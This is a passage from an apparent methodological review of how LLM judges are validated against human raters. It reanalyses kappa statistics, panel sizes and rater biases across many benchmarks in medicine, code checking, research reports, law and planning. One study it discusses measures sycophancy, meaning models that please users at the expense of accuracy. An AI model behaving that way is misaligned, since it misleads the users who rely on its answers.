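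GPT-4o was also one of the 23 models that Liu and colleagues tested. It ranked second on the descriptions, which it judged itself, and fourth on the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. It may have favoured its own descriptions, or it may be better at descriptions. An overall κ with radiologists cannot distinguish these explanations, because it does not show whether the remaining disagreements favour GPT-4o's answers.

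### How one judge scored both 0.83 and 0.51

The choice of reference label can affect agreement more than the choice of judge. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 and four medical experts compare 246 pairs of summaries. Each rater could prefer either summary or call a tie. GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83 per cent of the pairs but matched the expert majority on only about 51 per cent.

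The first figure is high mainly because the experts disagreed so often. All four gave the same verdict on only 19 per cent of the pairs. On the rest, they gave at least two different verdicts, so a judge picking one of the three options at random had at least a two-in-three chance of matching one of them. Over the whole sample, random picks would match at least one expert roughly 60 per cent of the time.

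The second figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the experts' combined verdict was a tie for 48.5 per cent of the pairs on average. A judge that always answered "tie" would have done almost as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's κ with the majority is roughly 0.24, calculated from the published label frequencies.

That does not show that GPT-4 was a worse rater than the experts, because their average κ with one another was between 0.04 and 0.24, depending on the dataset. With only two experts, the result would have depended on which two the team recruited and which summaries they rated. The lowest κ between any two experts (−0.23) and the highest (0.40) came from the same two people, on different datasets of about 50 pairs each.

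### Deep-research benchmarks

Outside healthcare, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared benchmarks for "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long, cited reports. They tabulate 12 benchmarks whose makers checked an LLM judge against human scores. In six of these, people compared whole reports and chose the ones they preferred, and for these six the table lists levels of agreement:

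| Benchmark | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | κ 0.87 | κ 0.72 |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | not given | 61.1% |

DeepResearchGym's 0.87 is the value closest to 0.88, but it measures agreement between people. The judge's κ was 0.72. In four of the five benchmarks with both figures, the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

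Ranking the benchmarks by these numbers would be a mistake. With two equally common labels, an agreement rate of 84 per cent corresponds to a κ of 0.68, well below 0.87. The 55 per cent would correspond to a κ of 0.10 with two such labels and 0.33 with three. Raters for ScholarQA-CS2 awarded gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports, with ties allowed, which is a different task from choosing between two. The number of systems compared also ranged from three to seven across the studies, and agreement depends on how similar those systems are.

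The table does not list the number of experts, so it cannot show whether the small panels in healthcare are typical of other fields.

### Easier tasks, small samples or selective reporting

The healthcare reviews show that small panels are normal in that field and that a κ of 0.88 is unusually high. They don't explain why some values are so high.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues attribute the differences in agreement to the type of task. They report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as checking documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured work such as assessing summaries, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning such as diagnosis. This is plausible, and Li, Li and colleagues also found that results were generally better for well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics. But the four studies cited for complex reasoning are among the five with 20 or more experts, while the structured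 group includes studies with one, two and seven experts. A large panel brings in more varied opinions, which could lower agreement even on an easy task.

The ranges also mix κ with correlations and other measures, and one of them includes a study that compared AI models only with each other. κ in that study ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is exactly the range the review gives for diagnosis and medical knowledge.

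Small samples would also produce some high values by luck. Suppose all ten studies in the κ plot had a true κ of 0.78, the median, and each measured it on 100 items with evenly split labels. On average, the highest of the ten results would be about 0.87 and the lowest about 0.68. The observed minimum is 0.59, which suggests that some of the differences between studies are real. The highest observed value is still likely to be somewhat too high, as it would be for a prompt selected from ten because it had the highest κ.

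Selective reporting is harder to assess. Only 10 of the 134 studies appear in the κ plot, and 13 of the 49 in the other review reported a κ. Neither review tests for missing results. A team that finds low agreement can rewrite the prompt, try another model or give up on the judge without publishing the low result. The two reviews also share some studies, so they are not independent samples.

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the size and make-up of the expert panel while keeping the judge and the answers the same. Comparing published studies cannot separate them, because the task, judge, experts and measure all differ between studies.

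## Benchmarks whose judge was checked by a few experts

A review gives each validation one line in a table. The original papers give more detail on who the raters were, what they labelled and which two raters each κ compares. Five validations from 2025 and 2026 include most of this detail, and none used more than seven human raters.

The κ values of 0.87 and 0.72 in Hwang and colleagues' table of deep-research benchmarks come from *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), whose judge scores long, cited reports. In *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge assesses static-analysis checkers written by AI agents. Each checker scans source code for a type of security flaw without running the code. Keough (2026) used a judge in *The Granularity Gap* to measure sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in eight variants of Google's Gemini. In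 *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), two judges decide whether a model's advice fits a country's documented social norms. In the fifth study, *What Users Cannot See*, two experts and two judges rate emotional support.

| Material | Human raters | Items | κ between humans | κ of judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7 co-authors, 3 per item | 210 pairs | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.89, by metric |
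| Code checkers | 3 people with computing backgrounds | 600 decisions | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Sycophancy | The author, 3 relatives, 1 other contact | 73 responses | 0.58 | 0.78 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Emotional support | 2 clinically trained experts | 60 responses | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.90), 0.69 (0.39 to 0.85), 0.40 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Cultural norms | 3 annotators | 65 responses | Not given | 0.72 and 0.73 |

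The brackets hold the 95 per cent intervals that the papers report. The other values have none.

### A 0.88 between two judges

The cultural-norms paper reports a κ of exactly 0.88, but it is not in the table because it compares two LLM judges with each other and involves no human labels. The judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, labelled each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm, and κ measures how well they agreed on which responses were aligned. Going by the number of scenarios in each test condition, they labelled about 170,000 responses, so the sampling error is tiny.

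The human check was much smaller. Three annotators labelled 35 responses each, including 20 that all three labelled, which gave 105 annotations of 65 responses. Like the judges, they saw the documented norm, so they could compare each response with a text and did not need to be familiar with the country. Their κ was 0.72 with one judge and 0.73 with the other. These values rest on less evidence than 105 independent annotations would provide, because 60 of the annotations cover the same 20 responses. Each judge matched the annotators' majority label on 18 of those 20. This gives a κ of 0.80, with an exact interval from 0.37 to 0.98 when chance agreement is held fixed.

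The two judges partly made the same mistakes, which can make them agree with each other more than with people. The Gemma judge disagreed with an annotator 15 times and was stricter than the annotator in 13 of those cases. The Qwen judge disagreed 14 times and was stricter in 12. The annotators called 59 per cent of the responses aligned, compared with about 49 per cent for each judge. The benchmark reports the average of the two judges' rates, which does not remove errors that both make.

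Arif and colleagues conclude that their alignment rates are conservative, which is reasonable for the rates themselves, but comparisons between test conditions are less secure. If the judges are too strict mainly on borderline responses, they will underrate conditions with many such responses more than others. The judges rated 17 to 27 per cent of responses partially aligned when the prompt gave no cultural information, and fewer when it stated a norm. They could therefore be underrating the first condition more, which would exaggerate the effect of stating the norm. The human check had only 105 annotations spread over three models and eight conditions, too few to show whether this happened.

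The first version of Keough's paper also reported a κ of 0.88, but this measured the judge's agreement with itself across three votes on the same response. It was a Fleiss' κ, which is used for three or more raters. The paper reported 0.49 for newer models, and Keough interpreted the drop as a collapse in reliability. The revised version withdraws both figures because the 0.49 had been calculated from a different judge's votes. The corrected values are 0.81 and 0.84, and they measure only the judge's repeatability.

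### One human preference, five judge metrics

For each of 210 queries in *DeepResearchGym*, three of the seven annotators read two reports by different systems and picked the better one for informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy. They did not know which system had written which report, the order was random, and they could not call a tie. κ averaged 0.87 across pairs of annotators. If the labels were evenly split, two annotators chose the same report about 93 or 94 per cent of the time.

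The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each report separately on several metrics rather than making this choice. The team then compared the resulting judgements with the annotators' preferences.

| Judge's metric | κ with human preference |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.89 |
| Citation recall | 0.86 |
| Citation precision | 0.86 |
| Insightfulness | 0.84 |
| Share of key points covered | 0.72 |

The 0.72 that Hwang and colleagues list for the judge is its score on key-point coverage, the lowest of the five. Alone, it suggests the judge falls well short of human agreement, while the clarity score alone would suggest the judge does slightly better than a second person. Quoting the 0.72 is defensible because Ning and colleagues call key-point coverage their primary metric for user satisfaction, but a reader needs all five scores. If all 210 pairs counted and the labels were evenly split, the exact intervals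 would be about 0.62 to 0.81 for key points and 0.80 to 0.94 for clarity. The true intervals are probably wider. The team left out a sixth metric because the judge produced too many ties, which suggests they dropped tied pairs from the other metrics as well.

A larger problem is that the table does not validate each metric separately, because the annotators only said which report they preferred overall and did not score citations or key points. Citation recall, for example, is the share of claims with at least one citation, whether or not the cited page supports the claim. It still agrees with human preference at 0.86, probably because the better systems in this comparison also cited more. The seven systems were very unequal, with clarity scores from about 9 to 90 out of 100. Two were built for short answers and served as a lower reference point.

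Agreement is much lower when the systems are closer in quality. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, several of them similar, and allowed ties. Their judge's citation scores picked the same winner as the experts' overall preference in only about 42 per cent of pairs. In a follow-up, experts assessed the citations directly, for the same claims as the judge, and agreed with it 69 per cent of the time on recall and 75 per cent on precision. Agreement among experts, and between experts and the judge, rose substantially when the team kept only three systems of clearly different quality. The experts agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time, but this rises to 82.9 per cent if a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement.

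The 0.87 therefore reflects an easy comparison as well as careful raters. Ning and colleagues conclude that the study validates their protocol. The study supports using the judge to rank systems as far apart as these, but it provides little evidence that the judge measures citation quality correctly or could separate two good systems.

### What pooling hides in *CheckerBench*

The judge in *CheckerBench*, Claude Opus 5, decides whether a checker's warning is a false positive, whether the agent's working process was good enough, and whether the checker captures the meaning of the flaw. He et al. sampled 200 submissions, half written for the Clang Static Analyzer and half for CodeQL, two tools for scanning code. Three annotators independently labelled all 600 resulting decisions without seeing the judge's labels, and their majority vote became the reference label. The main text reports only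 a pooled κ of 0.85 between the judge and the majority vote, but the appendix gives the underlying counts, which few validations do.

| Decision and tool | Both yes | Only judge yes | Only majority yes | Both no | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, Clang | 21 | 3 | 2 | 74 | 0.86 |
| False positive, CodeQL | 23 | 2 | 5 | 70 | 0.82 |
| Process accepted, Clang | 67 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 0.81 |
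| Process accepted, CodeQL | 76 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Meaning accepted, Clang | 59 | 7 | 4 | 30 | 0.76 |
| Meaning accepted, CodeQL | 65 | 5 | 3 | 27 | 0.81 |

In the fifth row, the judge and the majority agreed on 59 + 30 = 89 of 100 checkers. The judge accepted 66 and the majority 63, so chance agreement is 0.66 × 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.37 = 0.54, and κ = (0.89 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.76. With chance agreement held fixed, the exact interval runs from 0.59 to 0.88. The judge accepted 7 of the 37 checkers that the majority rejected, or 19 per cent. The decision in this row is arguably the most important of the three, since a checker that misses the meaning of a flaw is of little use, and the judge did worst on it.

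The pooled κ of 0.852 is higher than the six rows' average of 0.82 because of how the labels were coded. "Yes" counts against the checker in the first two rows, where it is the less common label, and in its favour in the other four, where it is the more common one. The two labels are therefore nearly even over all 600 decisions, which lowers chance agreement to 0.51, below that of any single row. If the first two rows instead recorded whether the warning was genuine, "yes" would favour the checker in every row. The decisions and disagreements would be the same, but chance agreement would rise to 0.60 and the pooled κ would fall to 0.82.

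Pooling also hides the direction of the errors. The judge gave 334 yes verdicts and the majority gave 332, but totals this close can conceal a bias. Sorted by their effect on the checker, 25 of the 44 disagreements were lenient and 19 were harsh. On meaning alone, 12 were lenient and 7 were harsh. Neither split is uneven enough to establish a bias.

A checker counts as a success only if it passes every stage, and no κ measures agreement on that final verdict. For Clang, the judge matched the majority on 92 per cent of process decisions and 89 per cent of decisions about meaning. If the errors were independent, the judge would match the majority on both decisions for about 82 per cent of submissions.

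The pooled result has an interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 if the 600 decisions are treated as independent. But they all concern the same 200 submissions, and He and colleagues note that an interval that accounts for this grouping would require the item-level records.

Even these counts cannot show whether the judge is as good as another annotator. The annotators split two to one on 57 decisions, so any two of them disagreed on 6.3 per cent of decisions on average. The judge disagreed with the majority on 44 decisions, or 7.3 per cent. Its average rate of disagreement with a single annotator depends on how many of those 44 were split decisions. The rate would be 5.6 per cent if all of them were, which is slightly better than the annotators' own rate, and 10.5 per cent if none were, which is clearly worse.

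### Three constructs in emotional support

The experts in *What Users Cannot See* came from a university's professional counselling programme. They scored 60 replies to 20 posts by people in distress, noting which of nine behaviours were present and how strongly. The study combines the nine behaviours into three constructs. "Soothe" is comfort, "Reframe" is offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" is agreeing with the user's view of what happened and who is to blame. The experts' quadratically weighted κ was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse.

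Any single figure would overstate or understate the experts' agreement. The 0.80 applies only to comfort. The average of 0.63 seems acceptable, but the experts agreed least on "Endorse", the construct behind the paper's main finding. The paper reports that a model told to act as a friend endorses users' interpretations more than one told to act as a therapist, and that lay raters often miss this. The interval for "Endorse" starts at 0.04, so the experts' true agreement could be close to the chance rate. The sample also favoured higher agreement, because the team oversampled replies to cover both low and high "Endorse" scores, which tends to raise κ. Those scores came from one of the two judges under test.

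The two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, had a κ of 0.75 with each other on "Endorse", about the same as on the other two constructs. A reader could not tell from that figure alone that trained people find it hard to agree on this construct.

Low agreement between experts also limits how well any judge can score. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, if two experts agree at 0.40, the reliability of their average is 2 × 0.40 / 1.40 = 0.57. A judge that perfectly captured what the experts have in common would then correlate with their average at only √0.57, or about 0.76. The judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 on "Endorse", and much of the shortfall there comes from the human labels. On "Soothe" the maximum is about 0.94 and the judges reached 0.67 and 0.72, so they fell further below it. The intervals are wide, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that "Soothe" needs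 a better judge and "Endorse" needs more experts or a clearer definition.

The study concludes that the judges' ratings can serve as scalable measures of all three constructs. That is premature for "Endorse", because the two experts agreed at 0.40 and so have not yet settled what the judge should measure.

### Raters who are authors, colleagues or relatives

Researchers often rate the answers themselves. The econometrician behind *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* did so, as did one author in Zhang and Coston's study, and all seven annotators in *DeepResearchGym* were co-authors. Using authors as raters costs nothing, and they know the marking criteria better than anyone.

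That knowledge is also the drawback, because people who have designed a benchmark together have usually discussed what a good answer looks like and share conventions that the written rubric may not contain. Their agreement shows that the team is consistent, but not that an outside expert with the same instructions would label the items the same way. If the team also wrote the judge's prompt, the judge may follow the same conventions, which would raise judge–human agreement as well. Ning and colleagues hid the systems' identities, which stops raters from favouring a system they like but does not remove shared conventions.

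Keough discloses that he was one of the five raters, that three others were members of his family, and that the fifth came from his immediate circle. They did not know which model had written a response, but they were not blind to the study's hypotheses. Keough calls the result a consistency check on the judge and not independent ground truth.

The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, matched the panel's consensus on 70 of 73 responses. It caught six of the nine responses the panel found sycophantic and raised no false alarms. Raw agreement is 96 per cent, but chance agreement is 81 per cent because sycophantic responses are rare, so κ is 0.78. κ is sensitive to each of those nine responses. It would have been 0.86 if the judge had caught one more and 0.69 if it had missed one more, which is why the published interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The exact interval for the share of sycophantic responses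 that the judge catches is also wide, at 30 to 93 per cent.

The first version of the paper reported a Fleiss' κ of 0.71 among three "primary" annotators and presented this as a sign that the construct was well defined. Keough has withdrawn the figure because no grouping of the released data reproduces it. It seems to come from an early draft, where he calculated it on 18 responses after excluding a fourth annotator who agreed with no one. Excluding a rater who disagrees inflates κ, just as picking the best of ten prompts does, and a reader who sees only the final panel cannot tell that anyone was excluded.

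The replacement figures are lower. Pairs of raters had an average κ of 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic, or 0.52 if the average includes a pair in which one rater gave every response the same label. The average κ was 0.21 when they rated how sycophantic the response was from 1 to 5. So raters who are close to an author do not necessarily agree. Familiarity with the rubric probably matters more than familiarity with the author, though neither study had an outside panel that could test this.

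The severity scores matter more than the verdict because the paper's central claims concern severity. The correlation between the judge's severity scores and the panel's average was only 0.23. The raters also seem to have understood the task differently from the judge. When a rater thought a response was sycophantic, they usually also thought it had failed to refuse. On the same 73 responses, the correlation between these two scores was 0.71 for the raters and 0.07 for the judge. Keough warns that the 0.78 is evidence about the verdict, not about the severity scores. He bases his main argument on comparisons with judges from other laboratories, which show that Gemini is not the only judge that separates the two scores but cannot show that people would separate them.

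### What a small panel can detect

A check on 100 answers is good at catching a very inaccurate judge. A κ of 0.88 typically corresponds to about six disagreements in 100 answers. If a judge disagrees with the raters on a fifth of all answers, the probability of six or fewer disagreements in a random sample of 100 is below 1 in 10,000. If it disagrees on a tenth, the probability is about 12 per cent. A result near 0.88 on 100 answers therefore rules out gross failure on that kind of material, but not a disagreement rate nearly twice the one observed.

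Small panels can also reveal a strong bias. If the Gemma judge in the cultural-norms study had been equally likely to err in either direction, its errors would split as unevenly as 13 to 2 less than once in 100 times, although repeated annotations of the same responses weaken that calculation somewhat. A small panel can also test whether a rubric is usable before anyone assesses the judge. The three annotators in *CheckerBench* had a Fleiss' κ of at least 0.80 on every type of decision, so the written criteria were clear enough for three people to apply separately. The criteria for "Endorse" were not clear enough for the two counsellors to do the same.

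A small validation sample can easily miss a judge's rare failures. If the judge overlooks a dangerous type of error that occurs in one answer in 100, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Oversampling helps only when the evaluator already knows what to look for.

A single pair of raters also cannot show how much the result depends on who they are, and the interval around κ does not account for this. A third counsellor might have agreed with the first on "Endorse", with the second, or with neither, and the 60 replies do not show which.

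## Studies with more experts, or experts of different backgrounds

A third counsellor would have given the study three pairs of raters instead of one. With only one pair, a study cannot estimate how much κ varies between pairs, no matter how many items the two raters label.

### Ten pairs from five experts

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find formulas that explain scientific data. To see how much the models already know, the team also asks them for each formula without showing any data. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the answer has the same form as the published formula. Five researchers with scientific training independently judged 135 answers by the same criterion, and κ for the ten pairs of researchers ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

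A team that happened to recruit the best-matched pair would have reported a kappa of 0.88, or "almost perfect" agreement, but with the worst-matched pair it would have reported 0.62 for the same answers and instructions. If the labels were about evenly split, as the sampling was designed to produce, the first pair disagreed on about 8 answers and the second on about 26.

Some of this spread is chance. If all ten pairs had a true κ of 0.76, the study's overall figure for the researchers, each κ measured on 135 evenly split items would have a standard error of about 0.06. The highest and lowest of ten independent results would then typically be 0.17 apart. The actual gap is 0.26, so the researchers probably differ in how they apply the instructions. The range among all qualified researchers is likely to be wider, because five people are a small sample.

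GPT-4.1's κ with the majority of the five was 0.77. A second judge, GPT-5.4 mini, checked whether formulas respect scientific constraints and how much of a hidden formula a model had recovered. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges fall within the human range on every task. That test is lenient, because a majority of five is easier to match than one person, and because adding people to the panel can only widen the range. On scientific constraints, the judge's κ with the majority was only as high as the κ between the two researchers who agreed least, so the judge was probably a little less reliable than another researcher would have been. The judges' κ with single researchers ran from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three tasks, so a study with one expert could have reported a κ as low as 0.66 or as high as 0.88.

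Agreement was much lower in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), where language models write planning briefs for invented military crises. Four credentialed planners each gave 190 pass/fail verdicts, 19 on each of ten briefs. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. On those items, a panel of two could have agreed on a pass, agreed on a fail or disagreed, depending on which two planners were on it.

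| Task | Experts | κ, lowest pair | κ, typical pair | κ, highest pair | κ, judge with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: same form as published formula | 5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Huang: scientific constraints | 5 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Huang: hidden formula recovered (quadratic weights) | 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Lafuente-Mercado: planning briefs | 4 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

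The last row overstates how well the judge does against a typical planner, because the judge's 0.54 leaves out the 26 tied verdicts, which were the most divisive, and measures agreement with a majority instead of with one person. In fairer comparisons that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report, the judge's κ with single planners averaged 0.40, against 0.43 among the planners. When each planner in turn was left out, the judge's κ with the majority of the other three averaged 0.46, while the omitted planner's averaged 0.52. The paper's description of the judge as a fifth planner is therefore about right, though it would be one of the weaker ones. The team also chose the judge's prompt using these same verdicts, which may have raised its figures slightly.

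### How often are raters who agree also right?

High agreement looks like a sign that the raters are correct. Whether it is one depends on how they go wrong. Suppose that half of all answers truly pass, and that each of two raters labels an answer correctly with probability a, whether it is a pass or a fail. Suppose also that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

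raw agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Chance agreement is 0.5, so

κ = 2[a² + (1 − a)²] − 1 = (2a − 1)²

For a κ of 0.88, 2a − 1 is about 0.94, so a is about 0.97, the same accuracy that Gwet's model gave earlier. If the raters differ in accuracy, the formula becomes κ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the same κ could come from one perfect rater and one who is right 94 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. In the running example, two raters agree on 94 of 100 answers. Suppose they share a mistaken convention, such as a guideline the profession has since withdrawn, that makes them both wrong on 20 of the 94. The table of counts does not change, so κ is still 0.88. Each rater is right on the other 74 agreed answers and, on average, 3 of the 6 disputed ones, for a total of 77 correct answers out of 100.

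When two raters disagree about a pass/fail answer, one of them must be wrong. Six disagreements in 100 answers therefore mean that the raters' average accuracy is at most 97 per cent, but they set no useful lower limit on it.

A third rater helps, up to a point, because two raters give one equation with two unknown accuracies, while three give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose a judge and an expert have a κ of 0.88, and a second expert has a κ of 0.70 with each of them. If all errors are independent, the judge and the first expert are each right 97 per cent of the time and the second expert 87 per cent. But the same values of κ would appear if the second expert were always right, while the judge and the first expert were each right on 85 answers in 100 and shared 12 of their 15 mistakes. The three values of κ therefore cannot show whether the rater who disagrees with the others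 is careless or the only one who is right.

Two specialists may make the same mistakes because they trained at the same school, work for the same employer or follow the same outdated guideline. Many teams also hold a calibration session, in which raters label practice items together and settle their differences before the real work starts. The session raises κ both by correcting misreadings of the instructions, which is useful, and by spreading whatever convention the most persuasive participant prefers.

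Sometimes a benchmark should measure adherence to a common standard. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues grade briefs against US joint planning doctrine, the military's published account of how staffs should plan. A brief that follows the doctrine is correct by that standard, so planners who share the doctrine are not sharing an error. This reply works as long as the benchmark claims only that high-scoring models plan as the doctrine requires. Showing that their plans are good takes other evidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept this limit, writing that experts would need to rate whole briefs against the source documents to link higher scores to better analysis.

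Known answers test correctness more directly. The *ENGTRACE* benchmark (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates problems from 150 templates in five branches of engineering. Three specialists per branch reviewed that branch's 30 templates, among which the team had hidden four faulty ones. All fifteen specialists rejected all four. They also solved one problem from each template by hand before seeing the stored solution, and 459 of their 504 comparable results were within 1 per cent of the stored value.

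The team tested LLM judges in a similar way, by misstating a rule or formula in each of 60 sound solutions without changing the numbers. Each of four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstatements as errors. The team could find this weakness only by planting errors, because judges that all miss the same misstatement agree with one another about it.

### One rule, two readings

Experts with the same training and grading rules can still disagree. In Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners for the Thai bar scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, using the official grading regulation and a model answer. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Alpha was 0.76 for examiners B and C alone, and 0.22 for A and C alone.

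Most of the disagreement comes from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the regulation does not specify how to grade that. Examiner A penalized the omission heavily, giving scores of 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave scores between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, the three examiners' alpha was 0.73.

If the team had recruited only B and C, it would have reported good agreement and missed that a qualified examiner could read the regulation as A did. The team held no calibration session because it wanted such differences to remain visible. Teams that do calibrate their experts would do well to keep the labels the experts gave beforehand.

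Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 LLM judges score the same answers. On the three disputed answers, 16 judges had an average score within B and C's range of 6 to 8. Another six averaged within a point of that range, and three averaged between A's scores and B and C's. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3, but its individual scores were 1, 0.5 and 5.5. None of the 26 consistently scored them as A did. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees best with the whole panel will therefore tend to get one that scores like B and C.

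The paper calls A's view the minority reading. Only one of the panel's three examiners held it, but that is compatible with anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent of all examiners holding it. If A's view is common in the profession, all 26 judges miss it, and their agreement with one another would not reveal that.

Averaging the experts' scores does not solve the problem either. On one disputed answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, with a mean of 5.3. Three leading judges gave the same answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to the mean, although the nearest examiner's score was 7. Averaging makes sense when experts differ because of occasional slips, but when they hold two different views of the rule, the evaluator has to choose one view or report the judge's agreement with each.

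Disagreement sometimes comes from the rubric itself, which the evaluator can fix. In *MA-Bench*, some items describe a planning mistake, and a "pass" means that the brief contains it. On the 22 verdicts about the most serious mistakes, the judge's κ with the planners' majority was only 0.21. The planners' notes showed that the reversed meaning of "pass" was the cause, and the team corrected thirteen items before grading the benchmark. Without the notes, the team could easily have blamed the judge.

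### Experts' agreement with themselves

A study can tell slips from real differences of opinion by asking the same expert to label the same items twice. Few validations do this, but *ENGTRACE* did. Its fifteen specialists also labelled 300 solutions by language models, and three specialists labelled each one. They marked whether each step was correct and whether each intermediate quantity was reached, and they also marked the final answer. Each specialist later relabelled seven solutions blind.

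| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Three experts, steps | 0.781 |
| Three experts, intermediate quantities | 0.880 |
| Three experts, final answers | 0.966 |
| One expert, first and second pass | 0.828 |

The 0.880 here is a Fleiss' κ among three experts. The question they were answering was easy because the correct value of each intermediate quantity was known in advance. They agreed less on whether a step was sound, which takes more judgement.

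The 0.828 probably reflects mostly the step labels, since the specialists agreed with one another even more closely than that on the other two kinds. If so, one expert's two passes over the steps disagree about four-fifths as much as two different experts do. More experts would help here because their slips would partly cancel out. But more examiners would not remove the Thai examiners' split over a missing citation, though they would show how common each reading is.

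Self-agreement also limits how high κ can go. Under the same assumptions as in the accuracy formula, two experts who hold identical views but each match their own earlier labels at 0.83 would match each other at about 0.83. A perfect judge would match either of them at √0.83, or 0.91. A κ of 0.88 between two experts therefore requires more consistent experts than the *ENGTRACE* specialists, an easier task, or slips that happen to coincide. Even 0.828 may somewhat overstate the specialists' consistency, because people can remember their first labels.

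LLM judges are usually more repeatable. Three judges in the Thai study scored the 15 answers three times each, and the alphas across each judge's repeated scores were 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877.

### Experts, lay raters and other models

The raters' background can matter as much as their number. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), AI systems propose astronomy research questions using only papers up to a cutoff date. An LLM judge then reads the abstracts of later papers and decides whether they answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. Two human raters labelled 90 of these questions without seeing the judge's labels. One was a non-expert who was also an author of a system under test. The other was a commissioned team of professional annotators, whom Mao treats as the expert.

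| Raters | κ on what became of the question |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Five LLM judges, each with the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Five LLM judges, each with the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Two frontier models with each other | 0.60 |

Mao concludes that the labels are too vague and that the judge is no worse than a human rater. The first conclusion is plausible, since even on the 31 questions where the professional team was most confident, its κ with the original judge was only 0.11. But the κ of 0.17 between one lay rater and one professional team could reflect either vague labels or the lay rater's lack of expertise. A κ of 0.17 between two professional teams would have shown that the labels were at fault, while 0.60 would have shown that the judges were well short of expert level. Mao treats 0.17 as a limit on how well anyone could validate a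 judge, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair that includes a non-expert. With 90 questions, the interval around 0.17 is also wide, roughly 0.02 to 0.32, so it does not differ reliably from the judges' 0.17 to 0.26.

Mao's warning about models is better supported. A team that validated its judge against another frontier model would have reported a κ of 0.60, more than twice what any judge achieved with a human. Models can also agree because they share a labeling tendency. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a κ of 0.71 with each other, but they used the label "answered" only two and four times in 90, compared with 25 times for the original judge, GPT-4.1.

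In the other low-agreement panels, too, judges agreed with one another more than the experts did. In *MA-Bench*, κ between pairs of judges was 0.61 to 0.70 on a larger set of briefs, compared with an average of 0.43 between planners. In the Thai study, three judges had an alpha of 0.77 and the examiners had 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the judges' alpha was 0.79 and the examiners' was 0.73, so almost all of the judges' higher agreement came from taking similar views of a point on which qualified people differ.

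*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The judge and the specialists each picked the better of two answers to 25 requests in each field. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 64 per cent. If both options are chosen equally often, these figures correspond to κ values of 0.36 and 0.28.

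The drop from GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench, with ties left out, may mean that LLM judges are less reliable on expert subjects, but it may also reflect answers that were closer in quality. Szymanski and colleagues recommend keeping experts in the evaluation, partly because lay users may not notice inaccurate advice or a neglected dietary restriction. The judge models of 2024 are now obsolete, so the percentages are of historical interest. The design still illustrates a trade-off between the number of raters and the number of items. With 25 requests per field, the difference between 68 and 64 per cent is one request, however many specialists rate it.

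### A jury that matched clinicians

The most favourable result for LLM judges comes from South African public hospitals. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had panels of two physicians agree on diagnoses for 300 real cases. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses of these cases, most of them by language models. They gave each diagnosis a score from 1 to 5 on up to four qualities, including patient safety. Second panels of clinicians rescored 30 of the model diagnoses. A "jury" of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored all the diagnoses, and the team averaged the three models' scores.

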